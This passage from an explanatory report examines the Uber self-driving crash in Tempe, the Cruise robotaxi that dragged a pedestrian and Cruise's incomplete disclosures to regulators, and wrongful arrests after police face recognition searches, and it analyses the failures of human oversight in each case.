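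Uber also chose to switch off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that there was no rule for which system's braking commands took priority. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash, by changing its radar frequency and agreeing on a priority rule with Volvo.

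Volvo simulated the crash with its own automatic braking system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, Volvo had a commercial interest in the result, and the car was travelling at the top of the speed range in which the system could react to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

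Uber had a sensible reason for the one-second pause, because an experimental car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles is also dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable. But it objected to the combination of suppressing Uber's own braking, ruling out hard braking to reduce an impact, and disabling Volvo's braking, which left the person in the driver's seat as the main safeguard.

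### The driver and her phone

Vasquez's phone account streamed a television show from 9:16 pm until after the crash at 9:58. Footage from a camera inside the car shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and the final glance began six seconds before impact.

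She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that drivers used to report faults. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said, according to Fox News, that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show played. Whatever she was looking at, she was not watching the road. The camera did not capture the phone's screen, so the footage does not rule out the lawyers' explanation. However, it shows her looking down at the console, and she had originally said that her company phone was on the passenger seat.

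An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. Four nights later, in the same street lighting, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes beside the road from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the NTSB used a more cautious distance of 243 feet from the impact, where the car came out of a curve. It calculated that a driver could have waited another 1.9 seconds from that point before braking fully and still have stopped in time.

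Even that seems to understate the margin. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the roughly two seconds needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds left before impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The car was 243 feet from the point of impact and needed 73 feet to stop, so the driver had 170 feet, or about 2.6 seconds, before she had to brake.

Vasquez could also respond quickly to an alert. When the system sounded one about 19 minutes before the crash because it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds. In Volvo's simulation, the collision warning that Uber had disabled would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. To stop in time, she would have needed to brake fully within about 1.3 seconds of hearing it, which is difficult but possible, and braking later would still have slowed the car.

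### From two people to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road with hands and feet close to the controls, while the other monitored the system on a laptop and noted its mistakes. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

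The second person had no brake pedal but could have shouted a warning. A driver would also find it harder to stream a show for 40 minutes with a colleague in the car. The tablet replaced that person's laptop, but it left no one else watching the road and gave the remaining driver an official reason to look away from it.

Uber's supervisors seldom checked on drivers by watching the recordings from the inward-facing cameras, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible offence. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and the true number was probably higher because they checked so rarely. Uber's policy called for dismissing all 18, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a bonus for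 her work in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB traced these lapses to an "inadequate safety culture", meaning that Uber lacked the people, plans and checks to manage risk routinely. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that the division had a team for the technical safety of the system, so the gap was mainly in how it ran its road tests.

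Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside, and this had not changed by November 2019.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the decline in a supervisor's attention after a system has worked well for a long time. The NTSB reviewed research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, which found that people notice a system's failures less often when those failures are rare. Improving the automation can therefore make its supervisor less likely to notice the failures that remain. A driver whose car needs help ten times an hour has to stay alert, but one whose car needs help once in several months gets almost no practice, and every glance away that ends harmlessly makes the next one seem safer.

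Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles at 11.2 miles a loop. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and concluded that Uber had neither adequately recognised the risk nor taken effective measures against it. In a separate statement, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also attributed complacency to Uber's managers, who had removed the second person because the testing was going so well.

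Complacency may not be the whole explanation. The word suggests attention that drifts during a long, dull task, but Vasquez's show began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had decided in advance to stream it. Months of uneventful driving may have made that feel safe, but it is unclear whether she had streamed shows on earlier trips.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph, which reduces the minimum braking distance from about 74 feet to 23. The chime and the lower speed are the more dependable changes, because neither relies on a person staying attentive without help.

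The problem has since spread to cars sold to the public. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* finds that drivers can disengage for long periods and that the usual check, sensing whether they touch the steering wheel, is inadequate. The agency later investigated two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, both cars were steering themselves while their drivers remained responsible for spotting hazards. In a related weakness, people supervising a coding agent can stop paying attention to its permission prompts, though a prompt at least shows them when to look.

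### Who took the blame

Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber (Streetsblog, 2019), and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

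The NTSB also put Vasquez first, giving her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency; Arizona's insufficient oversight; and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by methamphetamine. The agency does not assign legal blame, but readers may easily take the order of its findings as a ranking of guilt.

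Madeleine Clare Elish, then a researcher at the Data & Society institute, gives a reason to distrust that ranking in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that when a complex automated system fails, people may assign responsibility to a human who had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. Elish had presented the argument earlier at a conference on robots and law. We Robot's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes her doubts about the reassuring phrase "human in the loop", which implies that human judgement can always override the machine.

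Much of the Tempe record fits her description. Uber chose the software and the pause in braking, disabled the Volvo system, and assigned a single driver to the car. Only Vasquez, who made none of these decisions, was criminally prosecuted.

But she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or the steering wheel. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including on jaywalkers, and banned hand-held phones at the wheel. She had signed an agreement to follow its rules, according to the NTSB's operations report, and posters beside the drivers' lounge repeated the ban. Arizona law also prohibited watching a show while driving. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to take over in an instant. That is a fair question about the alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact, but a driver who was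 watching the road would have had several seconds to react.

Vasquez therefore deserved a share of the blame, but it was unfair that so little of it fell on Uber. Her lapse was serious but predictable, since Uber had already caught 18 drivers with their phones. A company that expects some of its supervisors to fail has to add safeguards that work when they do, and Uber had been removing safeguards. Prosecuting Vasquez did little to restore them, because Uber had already brought back the second person and Volvo's automatic braking by December 2018, 21 months before prosecutors charged her.

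## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, ran over a woman in San Francisco. Nobody was inside, unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, which had a driver who could have braked. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), developed and operated the robotaxi. A hit-and-run driver had struck the woman first and thrown her into its path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

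The main evidence is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. Exponent had the car's logs and video, so its timings are fairly reliable, though Cruise blacked out much of the annex. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, re-examined both documents without outside funding and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best possible light.

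### The two collisions

At 9:29 pm the robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards the far crosswalk, which the woman had entered against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
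| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | rising to 7.7 mph |
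| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent's braking calculation suggests that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent wrote that it might have hit her anyway. A braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to respond after the Nissan struck her. Exponent estimates that a human driver takes two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so a quick driver might just have braked in time.

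The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own route, so it did not slow down for a likely crash in the next lane. Koopman adds that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. He thinks this may have broken a California rule on driving near pedestrians in crosswalks.

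### How the software misread the impact

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or pulled it out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can be hit by other vehicles or block an ambulance. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Despite the name, the industry definition that Koopman cites requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

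The software located the impact from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. By then the woman was so low and so close to the front bumper that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar. Only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, for which Cruise had specified a milder response than for a frontal one.

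Even then, the car did not have to move. The milder response was to stop in the outermost lane, where the robotaxi already was. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software treated the car's position as unacceptable. The table shows how the two errors combined. Its middle row is an inference from Exponent's description.

| Impact recorded as | Lane edge on the map | Response |
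|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Right or wrong | Emergency stop, and the car stays put |
| Side | Right | The car is already in the outermost lane and probably stays put |
| Side (2 October) | Wrong | The car drives on to find a stopping place |

In Tempe, the software's changing labels for Elaine Herzberg helped cause the crash. Labels did not matter in San Francisco, because Cruise's software treated anything it hit other than a vehicle as a possible person. The design therefore allowed a car to keep driving after hitting someone if the impact seemed to be on the side. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that caused the crash. Apart from the map error, the system worked as designed, and Cruise had relied on it to locate a person its sensors could barely detect.

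The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made its wheels turn by different amounts. The software treated this as a mechanical problem and slowed the car to a halt after 20 feet. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software never identified a person under the car.

No published medical record shows which injuries came from which of the crash's three stages. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said that the pull-over "may have caused" further injury. Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse, and this seems very likely, since the car dragged her along the road underneath it.

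### What the remote staff could do

Cruise had contractors in Arizona who could connect to a car when it needed help, but nobody watched each car continuously. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the robotaxi was already pulling over. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one contractor saw the woman thrown onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview that contractor.

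The car paused for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Nobody can assess a crash in that time, so closer monitoring from Arizona would not have kept the dragging from starting. Once the car had finally stopped, the contractors could talk to the rescuers through it and keep it parked. A bystander had already called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

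Koopman argues that after a collision the car should have waited for the remote staff. On 2 October, a wait of perhaps ten seconds would have given the contractors time to see that the car had hit someone, a small delay even on a busy street. Waiting cars do block streets, and San Francisco officials had already complained about stalled robotaxis obstructing traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged a design that didn't wait.

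Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating". In a driverless fleet, engineers decide in advance how every car will respond to a collision, and the collision software at fault here dated from October 2021. People therefore oversee the cars mainly by checking the design before deployment and reviewing accidents afterwards, and outside reviewers need the company to tell them what happened.

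### What Cruise told regulators

An engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had received this information by the time Cruise briefed officials later that day. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the robotaxi and omitted the Nissan. They planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself".

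| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip ending at the impact, and a statement that the car stopped "immediately" | Cruise never showed it to them |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | A video that cut out before the car moved again | That afternoon |
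| California DMV | Disputed, but no explanation of the dragging | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | A phone call that omitted the pull-over | 19 October |
| City transport, fire and police officials | The full video, without interruptions | During the meeting |

The city officials noticed the car's second movement, had Cruise replay the video and asked whether the car had driven on with a woman underneath. Cruise said yes. NHTSA and the DMV could not have asked this if they had not seen that part of the video. One of Cruise's lawyers had called the movement the "biggest issue" before the NHTSA meeting, but nobody raised it when the video failed.

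NHTSA's rules require a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's written one-day and ten-day reports also left out the dragging. A paralegal drafted both, and a senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve the one-day report. Cruise included the pull-over only in its 30-day report, after GM pressed it to do so.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, citing the fact that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours. But it also recorded second-hand accounts of employees' relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, including the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's, although GM was also the firm's client.

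Regulators needed the missing facts immediately because the rest of the fleet was still on the road. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided not to, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The DMV could have made its own decision that day if it had known about the dragging. It learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

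This was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, which gave Vogt some grounds for confidence. But five million miles was too few to learn much about such a rare fault. Cruise later estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one every 10 million miles, a fleet would have about a 61% chance of driving five million miles without one.

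### Penalties and closure

The DMV said it imposed the suspension because the cars' behaviour was dangerous and because Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere on 26 October and recalled the software in all 950 of its driving systems. It reported that an update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Like Uber in its simulation of the Tempe crash, Cruise was testing its own repair against an accident it had already studied.

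Vogt resigned, other managers involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. In January 2024 the company offered $75,000 to settle the utilities commission's case, and the commission eventually imposed a $112,500 penalty. Also in January, Smart Cities Dive reported that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating. In September 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. That November Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient finding.

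These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for GM. Losing the permits and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars.

### Waymo's average and its shared faults

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much longer record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result and chose the comparison, but the estimated crash rate for human drivers would have to be more than five times too high for the difference to disappear.

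That same month, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) says the DMV acted because three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and because of a separate incident involving Highway Patrol vehicles. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says a driverless car had tried to pass a patrol car that was slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets, the second such halt of the year. At the end of November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

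The safety figure and the DMV's concern can both be right. An average combines every kind of driving, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. A count of injury crashes also leaves out incidents in which a car drives into a work zone and happens to miss everyone.

A fault can injure people repeatedly without changing the average much. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over Waymo's 270 million miles, and Waymo had 82% fewer, or 180. If Waymo's software contained a fault as rare as Cruise's, it would account for 3 to 27 of those 180 crashes. Repairing it would increase the reduction from 82% to at most 85%. Yet all of those injuries would have the same cause, and a single repair could have prevented the later ones.

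Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same road closure in the same way, as three of Waymo's apparently did on Route 101, whereas one human driver's mistake is a poor guide to what the next driver will do. One serious incident is therefore a reason to examine the whole fleet, even if its average safety record is good.

Shared software also lets a company correct a fault across its fleet faster than anyone could retrain every human driver. After a Cruise car hit a bus in March 2023, Cruise released one update for all its vehicles. But such fixes don't always work. The DMV found that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the company's corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May.

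The DMV's order to Waymo was narrower than its order to Cruise. Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and the company can test on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). This preserves most of the safety benefit while limiting exposure to the known fault. It also lets the regulator act before anyone is hurt, if it hears about near misses. The public learned of the patrol car incident from a clip that Potter describes as viral in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The public did not learn of the DMV's order until six days after it took effect.

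## Wrongful arrests after face recognition searches

A face recognition system gives police officers a list of faces, and the officers decide whether to make an arrest. On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a logistics planner with no criminal convictions, for a theft he had not committed, and held him for about 30 hours. Six people had handled the evidence before the arrest, and the search report carried a warning in capital letters that it did not justify an arrest.

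Much of the detail comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a university law clinic filed for Williams. A complaint is one side's account, and Detroit settled without admitting liability. But the city's police chief at the time, James Craig, publicly conceded the main failures and called the detective's work "sloppy, sloppy". The state examiner who ran the search also testified under oath.

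### From a blurred still to a name

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security cameras filmed the thief from above and at a distance, and a baseball cap shaded his face. Five months later, a Detroit investigator sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search.

The software converts each face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) explains that the software compares the faceprint from the police image with every stored one, scores each pair for similarity and returns a list of candidates, usually with the most similar first. The table shows an invented search with only three numbers per face. The faceprint from the police image is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. A smaller distance between two faceprints means a closer resemblance.

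| Stored photograph | Its numbers | Distance from the police image | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who looks similar | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |
| The thief, in different light | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.20 | 2 |
| A stranger who looks different | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.92 | 3 |

The thief comes second because the lighting changed the numbers computed from his face. If the collection did not contain the thief's photograph, the stranger who resembles him would still come first, with the same score.

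Jennifer Coulson, the state examiner, used two algorithms to search Michigan's driving licence photographs and mugshots, and a third to search the FBI's collection. She testified in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023) that each state search returns either 243 photographs or none, and the FBI search either 50 or none. She then compares features such as eyelids, nostrils and lips by eye. The right person is usually in the first 25 results if the police image is clear, but she typically checks up to 150 if it is poor. A poor image therefore leaves her with more people to compare and less detail to rule them out.

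Coulson chose an expired licence photograph of Williams. According to the complaint, the state also had a newer one, which had not come up as a likely match. That was a reason for doubt, because if Williams were the thief, the newer photograph should have matched at least as well as the expired one. The report she sent to Detroit included neither a similarity score nor the other candidates.

### How many innocent people a search returns

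Even very accurate software produces many false matches if the collection is large enough. Suppose that photographs of two different people match once in every million comparisons, and police search 40 million photographs:

40,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 40 false matches.

The list would have 40 innocent people on it, plus the culprit if the collection includes him and the software finds him. A collection of 250,000 mugshots, about the size of the one in St. Louis, would produce only one false match every four searches, but it is less likely to include the culprit. A collection of a billion photographs would produce a thousand false matches per search, and the closest of them would probably look very much like the culprit.

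Face recognition software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). But in a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US government's accuracy tests, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. The rates differed by up to a factor of 100. Newer software may have narrowed that gap.

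Police images are often much worse than test images. NIST's 2019 study used no surveillance video, so its results are of little use for judging accuracy on a picture like the Shinola still, which was dark, blurred and angled, with the face partly hidden by a cap. An earlier NIST test found far better accuracy at airport boarding gates, where people face the camera in good light, than at sports events. Police also add a step when an examiner picks one face from the list. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody has independently tested the technology as police typically use it.

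### Why the line-up was not an independent check

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. A shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. Bussa instead arranged for a security contractor to look at six photographs. The contractor had seen the thief only on video, and she knew that a search had already produced a match. She compared the photographs with a still from the video while Bussa and another detective stood nearby, and she picked Williams.

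Her choice added almost no evidence, because the software and Coulson had already compared the same video with Williams's face. The shop assistant would have been a better witness, but her choice would not have been fully independent of the search either.

In an ordinary line-up, police suspect someone for a reason other than his looks, such as a car's number plate. If he is innocent, he should look no more like the culprit than the other five people do, so a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six. A face recognition search selects a suspect because he looks like the culprit, so a witness is more likely to pick him even if he is innocent. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time, an innocent suspect in an ordinary line-up 17% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. The witness's choice would then multiply the odds of guilt by nearly five (80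 ÷ 17) in the ordinary line-up, but by only 1.3 (80 ÷ 60) if the suspect came from a face recognition search.

If the suspect were chosen at random from the list of 41 candidates, the odds of his guilt would be 1 to 40 before the witness picked him. Afterwards, he would still have about a 97% chance of being innocent. A careful examiner would do better than a random choice, though nobody knows by how much. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that many people could not tell such a lookalike from the culprit, so "of course they're going to pick him."

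The software can also influence examiners. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to accept a wrong print if the computer had placed it near the top of its list. This problem differs from the complacency in Uber's test car, where Rafaela Vasquez was not watching the road. Coulson looked closely and later described Williams's lips, cheeks and facial hair in detail, but more attention would not have told her whether he had been in the shop.

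### Six people and one resemblance

Bussa requested an arrest warrant on the day of the line-up. His request described the search result as a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor had not witnessed the theft. The table shows each person's role as described in the complaint.

| Person | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| State examiner | The still and the candidate photographs | Any evidence about Williams except his face |
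| Detective | A report with one name and a warning | The score and the other candidates, which he did not request |
| Security contractor | Six photographs and a still | Any sight of the thief in person |
| Sergeant from the timekeeping office | The warrant request | Experience of investigations |
| Prosecutor | The warrant request | The video, and the fact that the contractor was not an eyewitness |
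| Magistrate | The warrant request | The same |

None of the six had evidence connecting Williams to the theft other than his appearance. Police had a number plate linked to the suspected thief from other shops, but it had no connection to Williams. They never asked him where he had been. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit.

Officers arrested him in his driveway while his wife and two young daughters watched. He spent the night in a crowded cell with no mat to sleep on. The next day he held the still beside his face, and according to the complaint, the officers questioning him realised he was not the thief. They had no authority to release him, so he stayed in custody for about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

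The software had worked as designed by finding someone who looked like the man in a poor picture. The police misjudged what it could do and treated the resemblance as proof of identity.

Bussa had made a similar mistake before, in another case. In July 2019, police arrested Michael Oliver after a face recognition search and a line-up, and held him for three days. Oliver's arms are covered in tattoos, but the man in the video had none. *Oliver v. City of Detroit* (Kamani, 2026) records a settlement of $110,000.

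### Arrests in other cities

The Post found 23 police departments whose records were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated their face recognition matches. Fifteen of these departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence. Some of those people were probably guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one person pleaded guilty to theft. But the departments had usually broken their own rules, and officers had sometimes "confirmed" a match only by looking at the two pictures.

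The longest known detention is Christopher Gatlin's. Two men had beaten a security guard on a station platform near St. Louis, and after months without progress, a detective ran a face recognition search on a blurred image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. In the photo line-up, he put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man, but a detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

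Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler explain in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that a bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to a national mailing list, and someone on the list ran a face recognition search and replied with her name. The police did not know who had run the search or how. The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026) reports that an officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you." She had old convictions for writing bad cheques, which may have made the match seem more convincing. Posts on social media would have placed her in Oklahoma.

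In a very similar case, someone used a fake military ID to commit bank fraud in North Dakota, and police in West Fargo ran its photograph through Clearview AI, a search service with billions of pictures. According to A&E (2026), the search flagged Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota. US Marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that she spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer and nearly six months in custody altogether, while A&E puts the total at five. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reported in September that she was suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

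Police sometimes did little checking in other recent cases. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Robert Dillon, a Florida man arrested in August 2024, sued several police agencies in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, counted 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States as of April 2026. Two more cases bring the total to at least 16. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024, and Jason Vernau spent three days in a Miami jail that year. The software had identified Vernau correctly, but a bank had sent police a picture of the wrong customer. Checking the time of the transaction could have prevented his arrest.

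The true number is almost certainly higher, because defendants often don't know that police used the software. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell the people they arrested about the software. When the Post published a later investigation, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. Cases can also take years to emerge. The ACLU added Kimberlee Williams's arrest to its list nearly five years after it happened.

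Seven of the eight people on the Post's list in January 2025 were Black. This fits the differences NIST measured, but eight cases are too few to separate the software's errors from other causes, such as whose photographs are in police collections and which suspects officers search for.

### The police case for the tool

Police value face recognition most when they have a picture and no name. Even a list of mostly wrong candidates can be useful if officers look for other evidence and rule out the people who don't match it. Police credit the software with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions, but investigators also gathered phone location records and social media posts, so the figure doesn't show how many cases depended on face recognition.

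Louis Kelly, the prosecutor for Florence, told the Post that officers must be free "to use common sense and available methods". This is a reasonable argument about deciding whom to investigate, but a weaker one for arresting someone because two faces look alike, since officers cannot tell by common sense how many other people would look just as similar.

Nobody has published a reliable national count of police face recognition searches, the crimes they helped to solve or the innocent people they led police to arrest. Supporters can point out that the 16 known wrongful arrests are few compared with the thousands of searches police have probably run, but without those counts nobody can calculate the benefit or the error rate.

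### Warnings that did not stop arrests

Police departments already required a human decision in most of these cases. Coulson's report called Williams "an investigative lead only", and St. Louis's policy said that results should not be the sole basis for any decision. The ACLU of Maryland writes in a letter about the state's policy that in most known cases police had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway.

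These warnings call for further investigation, but an officer can treat a line-up as that investigation, even though it tests the same resemblance again. Police in Austin and San Francisco got around outright local bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run their searches, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*.

Detroit's first reform had the same weakness. In September 2019, after the magistrate approved the warrant for Williams but before his arrest, the department limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and required extra reviews of each match. It did not re-examine existing warrants. In a statement to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department said its policy included "three independent sign offs". Craig said he was convinced the policy would have prevented Williams's arrest if it had come earlier.

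But in February 2023, with that policy in force, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. According to the ACLU's brief in her case, the warrant request relied on a search result and a line-up built around it. Having reviewers check whether two faces look alike may catch a careless match, but it cannot rule out a different person who closely resembles the suspect.

The 2024 settlement addressed this gap. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The new police rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The table compares the rules with the failures in his case.

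| Failure in the Williams case | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| The image was blurred and shaded | Examiners reject unsuitable images and list any flaws in their report |
| The report did not mention his newer photograph | It must give the number and dates of the person's other photographs in the collection |
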